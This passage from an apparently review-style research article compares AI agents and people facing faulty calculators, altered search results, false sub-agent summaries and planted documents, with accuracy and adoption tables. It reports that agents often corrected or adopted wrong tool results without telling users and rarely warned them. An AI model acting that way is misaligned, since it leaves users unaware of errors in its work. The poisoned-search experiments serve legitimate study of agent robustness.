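Several studies from 2026, including the code-executor tests by Yang and colleagues, let agents make their own tool calls. The three calculator studies below mostly use word problems and don't repeat the 300 equations. Many of the word problems come from GSM8K, a public collection of school-level problems that take several steps to solve.

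Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, ran a pilot on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They kept the prompt and the agent's loop the same and changed only what the calculator returned. The agent solved 83% of the problems with correct results, 52% when the calculator gave it no useful information, and 14% with persistently wrong results. Because nothing else changed, the 38-point difference between the last two figures must come from the wrong content. *Tools Fail* could not establish this as cleanly because it compared different prompts. However, the pilot covered only one model, which is weak by 2026 standards.

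*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) tested eight models on 500 GSM8K problems, twice each. The prompt told the agents to use the calculator but not that it could be wrong. Each call had a 15% chance of a fault, so an agent that repeated a call had a good chance of getting the right result. A fault changed a whole-number result by 1 or 2 or swapped two of its neighbouring digits, and it shifted any other result by 5%.

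Adeniji and colleagues compared runs by whether the first call was faulty, which depends only on chance. Comparing all the runs that contained a fault with all those that didn't would be misleading, because agents that struggle with a problem make more calls and so run into more faults. For the model nemotron-3-ultra, comparing all runs this way gave a difference in accuracy of about 26 percentage points, while the comparison by first call gave 8.4. The table shows, as percentages, accuracy by first call and the share of wrong results that the agent went on to use. That share leaves out faults whose effect the researchers' program couldn't determine from the log.

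| Model | Accuracy, first result correct | Accuracy, first result wrong | Wrong results used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.6 | 88.0 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.9 | 86.6 | 11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.2 | 90.1 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91.6 | 82.9 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.7 | 81.8 | 4 |
| Mistral-Large-3-675B | 88.8 | 75.8 | 10 |
| nemotron-3-ultra | 87.7 | 79.3 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77.4 | 23.6 | 63 |

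Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, never repeated a calculation and used most of the wrong results. The other seven models used at most 11% of them. That is a much better record than GPT-3.5's or Command-R's, but the two experiments are too different for the comparison to show progress. GSM8K problems mostly involve small numbers that a model can easily recompute. These problems also came from the public training set, so some models may have seen the solutions.

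The agents often corrected the calculator without mentioning it. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 used 6 in its next step. Corrections like this, with no repeated call and no comment, followed 57% of the faults for that model, 85% for Mistral-Large-3 and 10% for nemotron-3-ultra. These shares are approximate because a program searched the text for phrases that would show the agent had noticed. When two people checked a sample from a smaller pilot, they agreed with 75% to 87% of the cases the program flagged, and the program missed between 29% and 50% of the cases they found. The Mistral figure comes from only two thirds of the planned runs because server errors ended the rest.

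Adeniji and colleagues then gave five of the models the same calculator for chemistry questions, which involve energies such as −46.2465 electronvolts. No agent repeated any of the 278 faulty calculations. The share of wrong results that agents used rose from 10.8% on the word problems to 63.1%, and for gpt-oss-120b it rose from 8% to 100%, probably because the models could no longer do the arithmetic without the calculator. But the faults also changed, from small whole-number errors to shifts of 5%, so it is uncertain how much of the increase came from the harder arithmetic.

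Making an agent check its work before answering can restore accuracy, at least on easy problems. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 31 problems in algebra, calculus, number theory and arithmetic, with at most one wrong tool result per run. Both models solved every scored problem when the tools worked. When one tool result was wrong, Haiku solved 21 of 29 and Sonnet 22 of 27. When the application stopped each agent before its final answer and told it to check its reasoning and tool use, both models again solved every scored problem. In one of these runs, a solver returned only one root, 8, for $x^2 - 11x + 24 = 0$. Haiku noted that quadratic equations usually have two solutions, factored the expression and found the missing root, 3.

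An optional check helped far less than a required one. When the agents could ask a fresh copy of the model to review a result, they did so in only 7 of 54 faulty runs, and accuracy stayed at about 80%.

The perfect scores after the forced check should be interpreted with some caution. The request to check also told the agents to flag anything inconsistent, so it worked partly as a warning, much like the disclaimer in *Tools Fail*. Each fault occurred only once, so in 11 of the 55 scored runs the agent got the correct value by repeating the same call, which it might have done without suspecting anything. The problems were also easy enough for the models to solve without tools. In Kraishan's longer simulated tasks, agents prompted to check after every call still detected wrong values less often than explicit errors.

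## How people respond to faulty calculators and instruments

In a 1980 mathematics education study by Reys, Bestgen, Rybolt and Wyatt, students and adults who were good at estimating checked their estimates on a calculator rigged to give wrong answers. *An Investigation into the Effect of Motivation on Learning Computational Estimation* (Craghead, 1991) reports that they usually accepted the calculator's answer and assumed their own estimate was wrong, but it gives no figures for how often this happened or how large the errors were. Later experiments, including Glasgow and Reys's *The Authority of the Calculator in the Minds of College Students* (1998), also used rigged calculators to test how far highly numerate people defer to them.

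### Calculators that add 15% or 120%

*When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) gives more detailed figures from three studies with a total of 482 undergraduates. The researchers told the students that they were helping to test a tutoring program. For part of the session, the students had an on-screen calculator that gave wrong results on a few problems and correct results on the rest. Students who repeated a faulty calculation got the same wrong result.

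In the first study, the calculator worked normally for half of the 240 students. For the other half, it added 15% to two results. The other two studies, with 120 and 122 students, raised this error to 120%. They also included one multiplication whose result had the wrong sign and another whose result was 3 too high. The last study offered a prize for good performance.

LaCour and colleagues counted a student as suspicious of a result if the student entered the correct answer after seeing the wrong one or typed the whole calculation at least twice. The table shows the share of suspicious students among those who used the calculator for the problem.

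| Calculation | Correct result | Result shown | First study | Second study | Third study (prize) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 60 | 21% | | |
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 114 | | 61% | 55% |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 7% | | |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | About 1,240 | | 15% | 30% |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | | 58% | 39% |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | | 26% | 38% |

The 55% and 30% come from the paper's counts (53 of 96 students and 28 of 94). The paper prints 52.21% and 38.30%, which don't match those counts, so the true figure for the division may be higher than 30%.

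These rates are low, but they aren't due to chance. Among students with a working calculator, fewer than 2% repeated the subtraction and none repeated the division.

A page at the end invited students to give feedback of any kind. In the first study, 4 of the 120 students with a rigged calculator used that page to report suspicion, although 20 had shown suspicion on the subtraction alone. Most of the suspicious students kept the problem to themselves, like agents that correct a calculator without comment, even though they believed they were testing software. When the errors were larger, 39% reported suspicion in the second study and 44% in the third.

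### What made students suspicious

The size of the error apparently mattered only in combination with the wording of the problem. Half of the students saw the subtraction as bare numbers, while the others read that their grandmother was born in 1942 and had to say how old she was in 1994. With the 15% error, the calculator showed 60, a believable age, and the wording made no detectable difference. With the 120% error, it showed 114, and students who saw the problems in words were much more likely to be suspicious than those who saw bare numbers. In the second study's statistical model, which covers both the subtraction and the division, the wording multiplied the odds of suspicion by about 8 (a logit coefficient of 2.12).

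When LaCour and colleagues compared all three studies, they found no significant effect of the larger error among students who saw numbers without context. Two years in the same century can't be 114 years apart, but few students seem to have noticed this unless the number was presented as someone's age. However, the students shown 15% errors attended a different university from the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of error size.

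A familiar setting helps less when it doesn't suggest a rough answer. In the word version of the division, students had to find the price per credit hour of four three-hour classes that cost 6,766 dollars in total. With the larger error, the calculator showed 1,240 dollars an hour, which would have made the total almost 15,000 dollars. Most students in both studies that used this error showed no suspicion, although one easy multiplication would have revealed it.

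In all three studies, students with better numerical skills were more likely to become suspicious. The students answered 28 other questions, on topics such as risk, fractions and probability, and each additional correct answer was associated with 13% to 27% higher odds of suspicion. But students who scored higher used the calculator just as often, even for −9 × −7. Students who became suspicious of a result didn't use the calculator less on later problems either.

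Several other factors made no clear difference:

- Results that broke a basic rule, such as the wrong sign for −9 × −7, aroused no more suspicion overall than results that were merely too large. Each kind of error appeared on only two problems of very different difficulty, so this is a weak test.
- In the first study, some students had to wait four seconds for each result. LaCour and colleagues hoped that the wait would prompt mental estimates, but it didn't increase suspicion.
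- The prize raised suspicion on some problems and lowered it on others, with no significant difference overall for the subtraction and division. It was small: twelve students drawn from the top 15% would each get a five-dollar gift card. A larger reward might have worked better.

The evidence on whether earlier suspicion carries over to later problems is mixed. Earlier suspicion had no significant effect in the second study and a very large one in the third. However, the statistical model behind the third study's result also has a standard error of zero for another coefficient, which suggests that the calculation went wrong.

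These studies don't show that estimating first protects people from wrong answers. The four-second wait was only an indirect way to encourage estimating, and the participants in the 1980 study had already made an estimate when they saw the wrong answer. A person who notices that an answer conflicts with their estimate still has to decide which number to believe.

LaCour and colleagues also included a problem on which the calculator worked properly, which was to simplify −5.25². By convention the answer is −27.5625, because the minus sign applies after the squaring. Only 7 of 120 students in the second study got it right. About 18% typed −5.25 × −5.25, which gives a positive number, and all of them answered incorrectly. Their input was well formed but wrong, as an AI agent's can be, and the result gave no sign that they had misread the notation.

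### Automation bias in medicine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. Aviation researchers first described it, and it has since been found in medicine, where the tools are much less reliable than calculators. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had chosen them. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

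| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The three groups did almost equally well with correct suggestions, so experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists scored 37 percentage points lower with wrong suggestions. Both columns are for readings with advice, so these differences include any benefit from correct suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones. If correct suggestions helped, the radiologists would have scored below about 80% without advice, and the harm from wrong suggestions would be smaller than the table implies.

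Doctors also sometimes fail to correct software errors in routine care. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from Swedish primary care. The software had diagnosed one of these two rhythm disorders in 988 patients and was wrong in 89 of them. Doctors left 36 of the 89 errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received unnecessary anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. Because the study was a review of past records rather than an experiment, it can't show how the same doctors would have read the ECGs without the software.

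### When it makes sense to trust the tool

Accepting a wrong result is not always a bias. Suppose that a tool is right with probability $t$ and a person with probability $h$, and that their errors are independent. If their answers differ, the odds that the tool is the one that's right are

$$\frac{P(\text{tool right})}{P(\text{person right})} = \frac{t\,(1-h)}{h\,(1-t)}.$$

If a calculator is right 99.9% of the time and a student is right 95% of the time, the odds are about 53 to 1 in favour of the calculator when they disagree. The good estimators in 1980 may therefore have been sensible to trust the calculator, since ordinary calculators almost never fail. A person needs to be nearly certain before overruling one. Someone who is 99.99% sure that a woman born in 1942 wasn't 114 in 1994 should reject a calculator's answer that she was, because the odds are about 10 to 1 that the calculator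 is wrong. This may be why the word problem helped only with the larger error.

ECG software deserves less trust. The Swedish diagnoses were right 91% of the time. If a doctor reads such recordings correctly in 95% of cases, the odds are almost 2 to 1 in favour of the doctor when the two disagree. The software can do much worse over a wider range of conditions. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* compared automatic readings with a detailed analysis for 526 patients and found that about 39% of the automatic readings were wrong.

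The same formula applies to an agent, with $h$ as its accuracy without the tool. It assumes that the person or agent already has an answer. Many of the students probably didn't have one, because they used the calculator to avoid working it out.

### Comparing students with agents

When the calculator showed 60 instead of 52, 79% of the students who used it showed no suspicion. In the word-problem experiment by Adeniji and colleagues, every model except Llama-3.1-70B used only a small share of the wrong results. The two experiments differ too much to show that most current models check a calculator more carefully than undergraduates do. The table compares the students' test with the word-problem experiment and with the 300 equations of Sun and colleagues.

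| | Students | 300 equations | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 15% or 120% added, sign reversed, or 3 added | Digit replaced, digits added or removed, or sign reversed | Off by 1 or 2, neighbouring digits swapped, or 5% off |
| Warning about errors | None | None in the main test | None |
| Effect of repeating the calculation | Same wrong result | No chance to repeat it | Usually the correct result |
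| What counted as resisting the error | Entering the correct answer or repeating the calculation | Giving the correct answer | Not using the wrong value afterwards |

Students and agents are scored differently, which skews the comparison in both directions. A student who typed the subtraction twice, saw 60 both times and entered 60 counted as suspicious, but an agent that did the same would count as having used the wrong value. The suspicion rates therefore probably overstate how many students avoided the wrong answer. They also leave out students who did the subtraction in their heads and never used the calculator. Agents do get credit for ignoring a calculator's result and doing the sum themselves, as many did in the word-problem experiment.

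LaCour and colleagues measured general numerical skill but didn't test the students on the same problems without a calculator, so the students' override rate can't be calculated. Nearly all students with a working calculator solved the subtraction, but that doesn't show how many could have done it in their heads. The radiologists' results also lack a score without advice for comparison.

Motivation is harder to match between students and models. The students took part for course credit, and even those with a chance of a prize had little to lose by accepting a wrong result. Checking also took effort, which they were using the calculator to avoid. A model has no comparable wish to finish early, although its training and instructions may favour short answers or reliance on tools. Warnings would be easier to compare, but none of the three student studies included one, so there is no human figure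 to compare with the disclaimer's effect on models.

The human results show that people, like language models, sometimes accept wrong outputs without comment, and that those with the skill to catch an error often miss it. These results don't provide a rate that a good agent should beat, because the experiments described so far gave people and models different tasks. Setting such a rate would require giving both the same problems, wrong results, instructions and chances to retry, and also testing both without a tool. The student problems would be simple to adapt for an agent, but they would need new numbers, since a model may have learned from the published paper which results are wrong.

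## Altered search results, sub-agent reports and code outputs

Most of the calculator experiments tested a single tool. Yang and colleagues gave the same 14 models a web search tool, a sub-agent that summarises documents, and a code executor, and ran every test three times. Their results show whether a model that resists errors from one tool also resists errors from the others.

### Three tools and three tasks

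The search task used 418 questions from FreshQA, a public set of factual questions, as it stood on 21 April 2026. Agents searched through Tavily, a commercial search service. Each query returned up to five results. An editing model, GPT-5.6-Luna, altered them as described earlier. If no result addressed the question, it added the planted answer to the most relevant one.

In the summarising task, a user asked for summaries of three documents at a time. The 45 documents were 15 older papers, 15 papers published after every model's training data ended, and 15 nineteenth-century novels. For each document, the sub-agent returned five sentences and never the text itself.

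The code task had 300 expressions, 50 each of addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. The agent wrote a program, and the application changed every number it printed according to the formula given earlier, $o' = s \cdot o \cdot r^{d}$ with $r = 1 + p/100$. One problem asks for the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is 7.047. If $p$ is 25, the sign stays the same and the number grows, the agent sees

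$$o' = 7.047 \times 1.25 \approx 8.809.$$

An agent that calculates 2.5 to the seventh power, about 610, can tell that the answer must be just above 7. Many of the errors were smaller than this one, because the procedure is more likely to produce low values of $p$ and half of the mild ones are below 10.

### Adoption and override rates

Each cell in the table gives the adoption rate followed by the override rate, in percent. The rates are for the most plausible alteration of each tool's output: search results with a real value that is easily confused with the correct one, a summary with a false main claim, and program output with a mild numerical error.

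| Model | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 75.7 / 66.4 | 38.6 / 21.4 | 37.9 / 34.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 57.7 / 44.1 | 35.5 / 22.7 | 19.2 / 17.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 81.9 / 75.2 | 42.2 / 21.5 | 52.2 / 52.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 63.1 / 38.5 | 32.5 / 24.0 | 39.4 / 37.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 41.1 / 21.3 | 36.4 / 23.4 | 8.3 / 7.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.0 / 30.0 | 45.4 / 30.2 | 23.8 / 20.7 |
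| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0 / 48.6 | 22.5 / 14.1 | 20.4 / 14.9 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 78.9 / 69.8 | 61.4 / 49.0 | 21.0 / 14.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.0 / 66.0 | 23.9 / 19.1 | 48.8 / 49.1 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.4 / 76.4 | 40.5 / 31.3 | 60.4 / 60.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.2 / 69.6 | 28.6 / 14.4 | 58.0 / 59.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81.4 / 74.9 | 54.9 / 33.0 | 54.6 / 55.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.4 / 49.5 | 49.0 / 33.8 | 48.4 / 42.8 |
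| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.7 / 59.1 | 49.9 / 37.3 | 4.9 / 4.7 |
| Average | 68.0 / 56.4 | 40.1 / 26.8 | 35.5 / 33.5 |

No model did well with all three tools. Muse Glimmer almost never accepted a wrong calculation but adopted two thirds of the wrong search answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted wrong search answers least often, yet it passed on more than a third of the sub-agent's false claims. Doing well with one tool is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well with the others.

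The averages understate the sub-agent's influence, because an agent can pass on a false claim only if its summary covers that point. Yang and colleagues also tested six of the models with correct outputs. These models included the true claim in 68.1% of their summaries when the sub-agent reported it, and the false claim in 39.0% when it reported that instead, which is more than half as often. In search, the same six models answered correctly 94.2% of the time when the results were correct.

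The search average of 68.0% probably overstates how much the models relied on the tool. Many of the planted answers used to be correct, such as Olaf Scholz as German chancellor, so a model with old training data may have given them anyway. The override rate, which mostly avoids this problem, was still 56.4%. For example, all 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but when given the altered results, several answered Albert II, a monkey that reached space in 1949 without going into orbit.

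The override rates for code are the most surprising because the models needed the tool least. The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the expressions without it, but when the program printed a wrong number, they adopted it on 49% to 60% of the items they could solve. The sub-agent's average override rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 41%, because the models' own summaries contained the relevant claim only 28.8% of the time, which leaves few known items.

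The models adopted less believable answers less often, though not rarely. When the search results gave the answer to some other question, average adoption was 12.6% and the override rate was 6.6%. These answers were assigned mechanically, so some may have fit their new question by chance, and the true rate for absurd answers like "11" as the chancellor could be lower. Fictitious names and impossible numbers had higher rates, with 36.9% adoption and a 26.8% override rate. An invented name is hard to rule out because no model has information about everyone. Adoption was 24.5% even for the more severe numerical errors, and 27.3% for false claims added to a true summary.

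When agents adopted a wrong search answer or calculation, they warned the user in only 4.2% of final answers. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which added a warning to about half of the wrong search answers it adopted, the rate was 1.5%. Most models called the tools, especially the code executor, more often when the results were wrong, so they may have noticed more problems than they reported.

### Four frontier models

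Most of the 14 models are small or inexpensive, so Yang and colleagues also ran the search test on four stronger models, using 90 of the questions and one attempt per question. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Correct without search | Saw the planted answer | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 52.0 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9 | 60.0 | 59.3 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6 | 72.2 | 49.2 | 40.0 |
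| Grok 4.6 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 48.9 | 34.9 |

These rates are lower than those of most of the 14 models, but both Gemini models did better on the full set. The test is too small to rank the four. Claude Sonnet 5 saw the planted answer on only 54 questions, and the confidence interval for its override rate runs from 14% to 55%. A question counted as known if the model answered it correctly even once without search, so some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

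### Harder tasks

Three further tests used questions closer to real work. MuSiQue questions require the agent to combine two to four facts. QuALITY has multiple-choice questions about long texts, and GSM-Hard replaces the small numbers in school word problems with large ones. The table again gives average percentages.

| Task | Tool | Models | Correct without tool | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
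| MuSiQue, 60 questions | Search | 3 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 47.3 |
| QuALITY, 60 questions | Sub-agent | 7 | 40.3 | 94.7 | 91.9 |
| GSM-Hard, 871 problems | Code executor | 7 | 72.3 | 21.5 | 21.4 |

The QuALITY results are the weakest evidence of overreliance, despite how alarming the figures look. The sub-agent read the text and returned a report of eight to ten sentences, one of which supported a wrong option. The main agent never saw the text. With a correct report, agents chose the right option 99.2% of the time, so they had good reason to follow the reports. Without a report they scored 40.3%, and random guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of the items counted as known were probably guesses that happened to be right twice. The test does show that one false sentence from a sub-agent can decide the final answer when the main agent has no access to the source.

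The GSM-Hard results show the opposite. GPT-5.4-mini adopted 17.5% of the wrong results there, compared with 75.1% on the 300 bare expressions. Both figures cover only wrong results with an unchanged sign. GSM-Hard's word problems mostly need basic arithmetic, while a third of the bare expressions are logarithms and powers, which are harder to check by estimate. The story in a word problem also gives some idea of how large the answer should be. Adeniji and colleagues likewise found low rates on word problems. But the rates still varied widely between models, from about 2% for Gemma-4-12B to 36% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

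### Two faulty tools at once

Agents often look up a fact with one tool and calculate with another. To imitate this, Yang and colleagues combined nine facts about literature with six arithmetic operations to make 54 problems. A problem might ask who wrote a certain novel, assign each author a number in a table, and have the agent multiply that number by another. The agent found the fact through search or a sub-agent and did the arithmetic with the code executor. Each mistake leads to a different answer, so a program can detect whether the agent adopted the wrong fact, the wrong calculation or both.

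When the tools returned correct results, six models solved 98.4% of the problems using search and 98.8% using the sub-agent. When the results were faulty, accuracy fell to 19.8% with search and 26.2% with the sub-agent.

Accuracy falls so steeply because either error alone makes the answer wrong. With search, agents adopted the wrong fact in 62.6% of the runs in which they received it and the wrong calculation in 52.7%. If they adopted the two errors independently, they would avoid both in $0.374 \times 0.473 \approx 18\%$ of runs. The same estimate for the sub-agent, with rates of 49.1% and 55.0%, gives 23%. Both estimates are close to the observed accuracy, so there is little sign that catching one error made agents more careful about the other. The estimates are rough, partly because one of the six models, GPT-OSS-20B, received both errors in only 10 or 11 of its 54 runs per combination.

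### Tool return, user message or context passage

Yang and colleagues tested whether models accept wrong content because a tool returned it or would accept it from any source. They gave six models the same kinds of altered content in three forms: as a tool return, as something the user had found or been told, and as a passage under the heading "Context". The table shows the average adoption rates in percent.

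| Content | Tool return | User message | Context passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4 | 77.4 | 82.7 |
| Document summaries | 39.0 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Calculation results | 40.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

For search results and summaries, it made little difference on average whether the wrong information came from the tool or the user, although Gemma-4-31B adopted 66.0% of wrong search answers from the tool and 83.7% from the user. The source mattered far more for calculations, where the models nearly always ignored a wrong number in the prompt and worked out the answer themselves.

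This doesn't show that the models trust tools blindly, because an agent that has written a correct program has good reason to believe its output. Computers very rarely misprint a number, while a number in a user's message comes with no support. The instructions also differed, since only the tool version told the model to use the code executor, and the model had no tool to call in the other two versions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions differ in more than presentation.

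The result matters for how researchers test agents. A test like the one by Sun and colleagues, in which the prompt already contained the calculator's output, could find that current models almost never adopt the wrong output, and so miss the problem.

### One false document among true ones

The search tests described so far removed the right answer from everything the agent could find. Other tests leave the true documents in place and add a false one, so an agent that looks for counterevidence can find it. An early example, *SafeSearch* (Dong and colleagues, 2025), tested 17 models on 300 cases with unreliable search results and found that such results can make an agent's answer less safe.

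*DRNoise* (Nie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of a single false document. Each of its 100 tasks is a question about invented business records. One question is which supplier held a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate chains of records, such as certificate entries and delivery logs, lead to the correct answer, Brindle Components, but no single document states it. The false document, a short trade-magazine review, directly names Orison Fabrication instead.

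The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents solved with and without the false document. The last column shows how often agents switched to the planted answer on tasks they had solved without the document. This measure is similar to the override rate, but its baseline is a clean run rather than an answer given without tools.

| Model | Without false document | With false document | Switched to planted answer |
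|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

GPT-5.4 switched answers far more often in *DRNoise* than in the FreshQA test, where it abandoned correct answers 36.5% of the time. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but it may matter that the model already remembered the right answer in FreshQA, while in *DRNoise* it had to piece the answer together from records about fictional companies.

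The search logs suggest that agents failed partly because they stopped searching before they had enough evidence. In all 100 of GPT-5.4's runs with the false document, the search returned both that document and at least one true record. The agent searched 4.5 times on average, compared with 7.1 without the false document, and it retrieved a complete chain of records in 16 runs, compared with 45. When Nie and colleagues put all the records directly into the prompt, GPT-5.4 solved every task without the false document and 91 with it, so it could usually reconcile the evidence when it had all of it. Stopping early doesn't explain every failure, because in two of the three runs that Nie and colleagues examine closely, the agent gave the false answer after it had received records that refuted it.

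Shah and Ozgur (2026) report a similar collapse in *Synthetic Web*. They generated four small imitation internets with 15,476 articles about invented people, companies and events, and wrote 587 questions about them. In the altered condition, they placed a false article at the top of the agent's first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though several independent articles supported the correct answer and the agent could search up to 100 times. Agents rarely searched more when sources disagreed and remained highly confident in their wrong answers. All six models tested were from OpenAI and are no longer recent.

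The studies disagree about what makes a false document effective. Shah and Ozgur stress its position at the top of the search results, but they report no comparison with lower positions in their main test. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested different positions, using 5,933 misleading documents and agents that write long research reports, and found that position had limited influence. Adding more false documents after the first also had little effect. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites work that found that the number of planted entries does matter. In that work, agents that cross-check often diluted the influence of a single planted page, but planting an entry in the results of every query was much more effective. The studies may disagree because they used different agents and kinds of question.

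The apparent source of a planted claim sometimes affects whether an agent accepts it. In *DRNoise*, of the tasks GPT-5.4 had solved, it switched to the planted answer on 84.0% when the claim was presented as coming from a trade review, 82.7% when it was presented as an official audit report, and 54.3% when it was presented as a hedged, anonymous forum post.

### Wrong evidence compared with no evidence

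An agent's lower score with faulty search results than with clean ones doesn't show whether it would have done better without search. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for arithmetic in their calculator pilot and ran their main tests on search, where the tool returned the right Wikipedia text, unrelated paragraphs or no evidence. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several pages, they scored the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one from 0 to 100.

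| Model | No evidence | Correct evidence | Unrelated paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.7 | 65.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3 | 44.8 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9 | 39.1 | 0.1 |

GPT-4o did far worse with a search tool that always returned the wrong text than with no search tool. The result was similar with more believable text. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5 when it received paragraphs on the right topic that didn't contain the answer.

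These scores measure lost accuracy, not adoption, because the paragraphs contained no planted answer. On FEVER, a fact-checking task with only a few possible verdicts, unrelated paragraphs reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 67.1% with no evidence to 11.0%, well below random guessing. The agent may often have answered that the evidence was insufficient, which would be reasonable given the paragraphs, but it still failed to use knowledge from its training.

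A temporary fault did much less damage. When Qwen2.5-7B received misleading evidence early on but correct evidence from later searches, it scored 39.1, not far below its clean score. In *Synthetic Web*, by contrast, one false article in the first search was enough to ruin most answers. The results probably differ because an irrelevant paragraph doesn't answer the question, so the agent keeps searching, while a false article that does answer it gives the agent a reason to stop.

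Two other studies support this explanation. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added documents that were entirely true but answered a slightly different question. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3, and it fell further when the document looked more like an answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) analyzed search logs and found that four models used only 25% to 32% of the supporting evidence they retrieved, and mostly kept searching for confirmation of their own guesses.

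Agents can therefore rely too little on scattered evidence and too much on a document that states an answer, true or false. In a *DRNoise* test with GPT-5.4, Nie and colleagues kept the false document in the collection but replaced one chain of records with a true report that stated the correct answer directly. Accuracy rose from 12% to 63%.

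## The size of the error and the model's own confidence

The refund of 414.60 euros is about 6% too low. An agent that accepts it might still reject 44.16 euros, and it might reject both if it were sure of its own answer. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured the effects of error size and model confidence before most of the tool experiments existed. The six models it tested made no tool calls. Wu and colleagues gave them a question and a reference passage in which they had changed the answer by different amounts. Newer models have since replaced all six.

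### Passages that are wrong by degrees

The 1,294 questions covered drug doses, news, Olympic records, years, names and places. For doses, news and records, Wu and colleagues multiplied the correct number by each of ten factors between 0.1 and 10. They moved years by up to a century in either direction. They changed names and places at three levels, which the paper calls slight, significant and comical. For example, they replaced Miami with Fort Lauderdale at the first level, the invented Marisole at the second and Miameme at the third.

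One question asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation. The correct answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 when given no passage. It accepted a passage that gave 30 and a false one that gave 45, but kept its answer of 20 when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300. The pattern has exceptions, since 12 is closer to 20 than 45 is, but over the whole set, models agreed with the passage less often as the error grew. The stronger models accepted fewer wrong values to begin with, and their acceptance fell more steeply. For errors of the same size, Claude Opus followed the passage 30% less often than GPT-4o.

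When a model answered correctly without the passage and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o gave the passage's answer in 60.8% of cases and Claude Opus in 31.3%. When only the passage was right, both models gave its answer in about 90% of cases, so Claude Opus wasn't just ignoring what it read.

Every question appeared with every level of error, so the large errors weren't concentrated on easier questions. The paper is unclear about how it measures an error's size, describing it once as the distance from the model's own answer and once as the distance from the correct answer. These differ whenever the model is wrong. Some questions may also be faulty. For example, one gives 49.45 as the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating. If that is a time in seconds, it is impossible, because the skater would have averaged over 700 kilometres an hour.

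### Confidence from token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability. If the answer $a$ to question $q$ consists of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$, a simple measure of confidence is

$$c(a \mid q) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(t_i \mid q, t_{<i})\right),$$

where $t_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $t_i$. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities, so long answers don't score lower just because they have more tokens. *When to Trust Context* (2025) uses the same average of logarithms and separates it from how often the model gives the right answer over many attempts. A model can be very sure of a wrong answer, or give a correct one with low confidence.

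Wu and colleagues measured confidence in the answer each model gave without a passage, for the three models whose probabilities they could obtain. More confident models followed the passage less often on all six topics. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, so even a model with complete confidence would be only 10 to 45 percentage points less likely to follow the passage than one with none. GPT-4 followed the passage less often, and its confidence had more influence, when the prompt allowed it to use its own judgement than when the prompt required it to rely strictly on the passage.

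Confidence is also an unreliable guide to whether the model is right. The table shows percentages for GPT-4o without a passage.

| Topic | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
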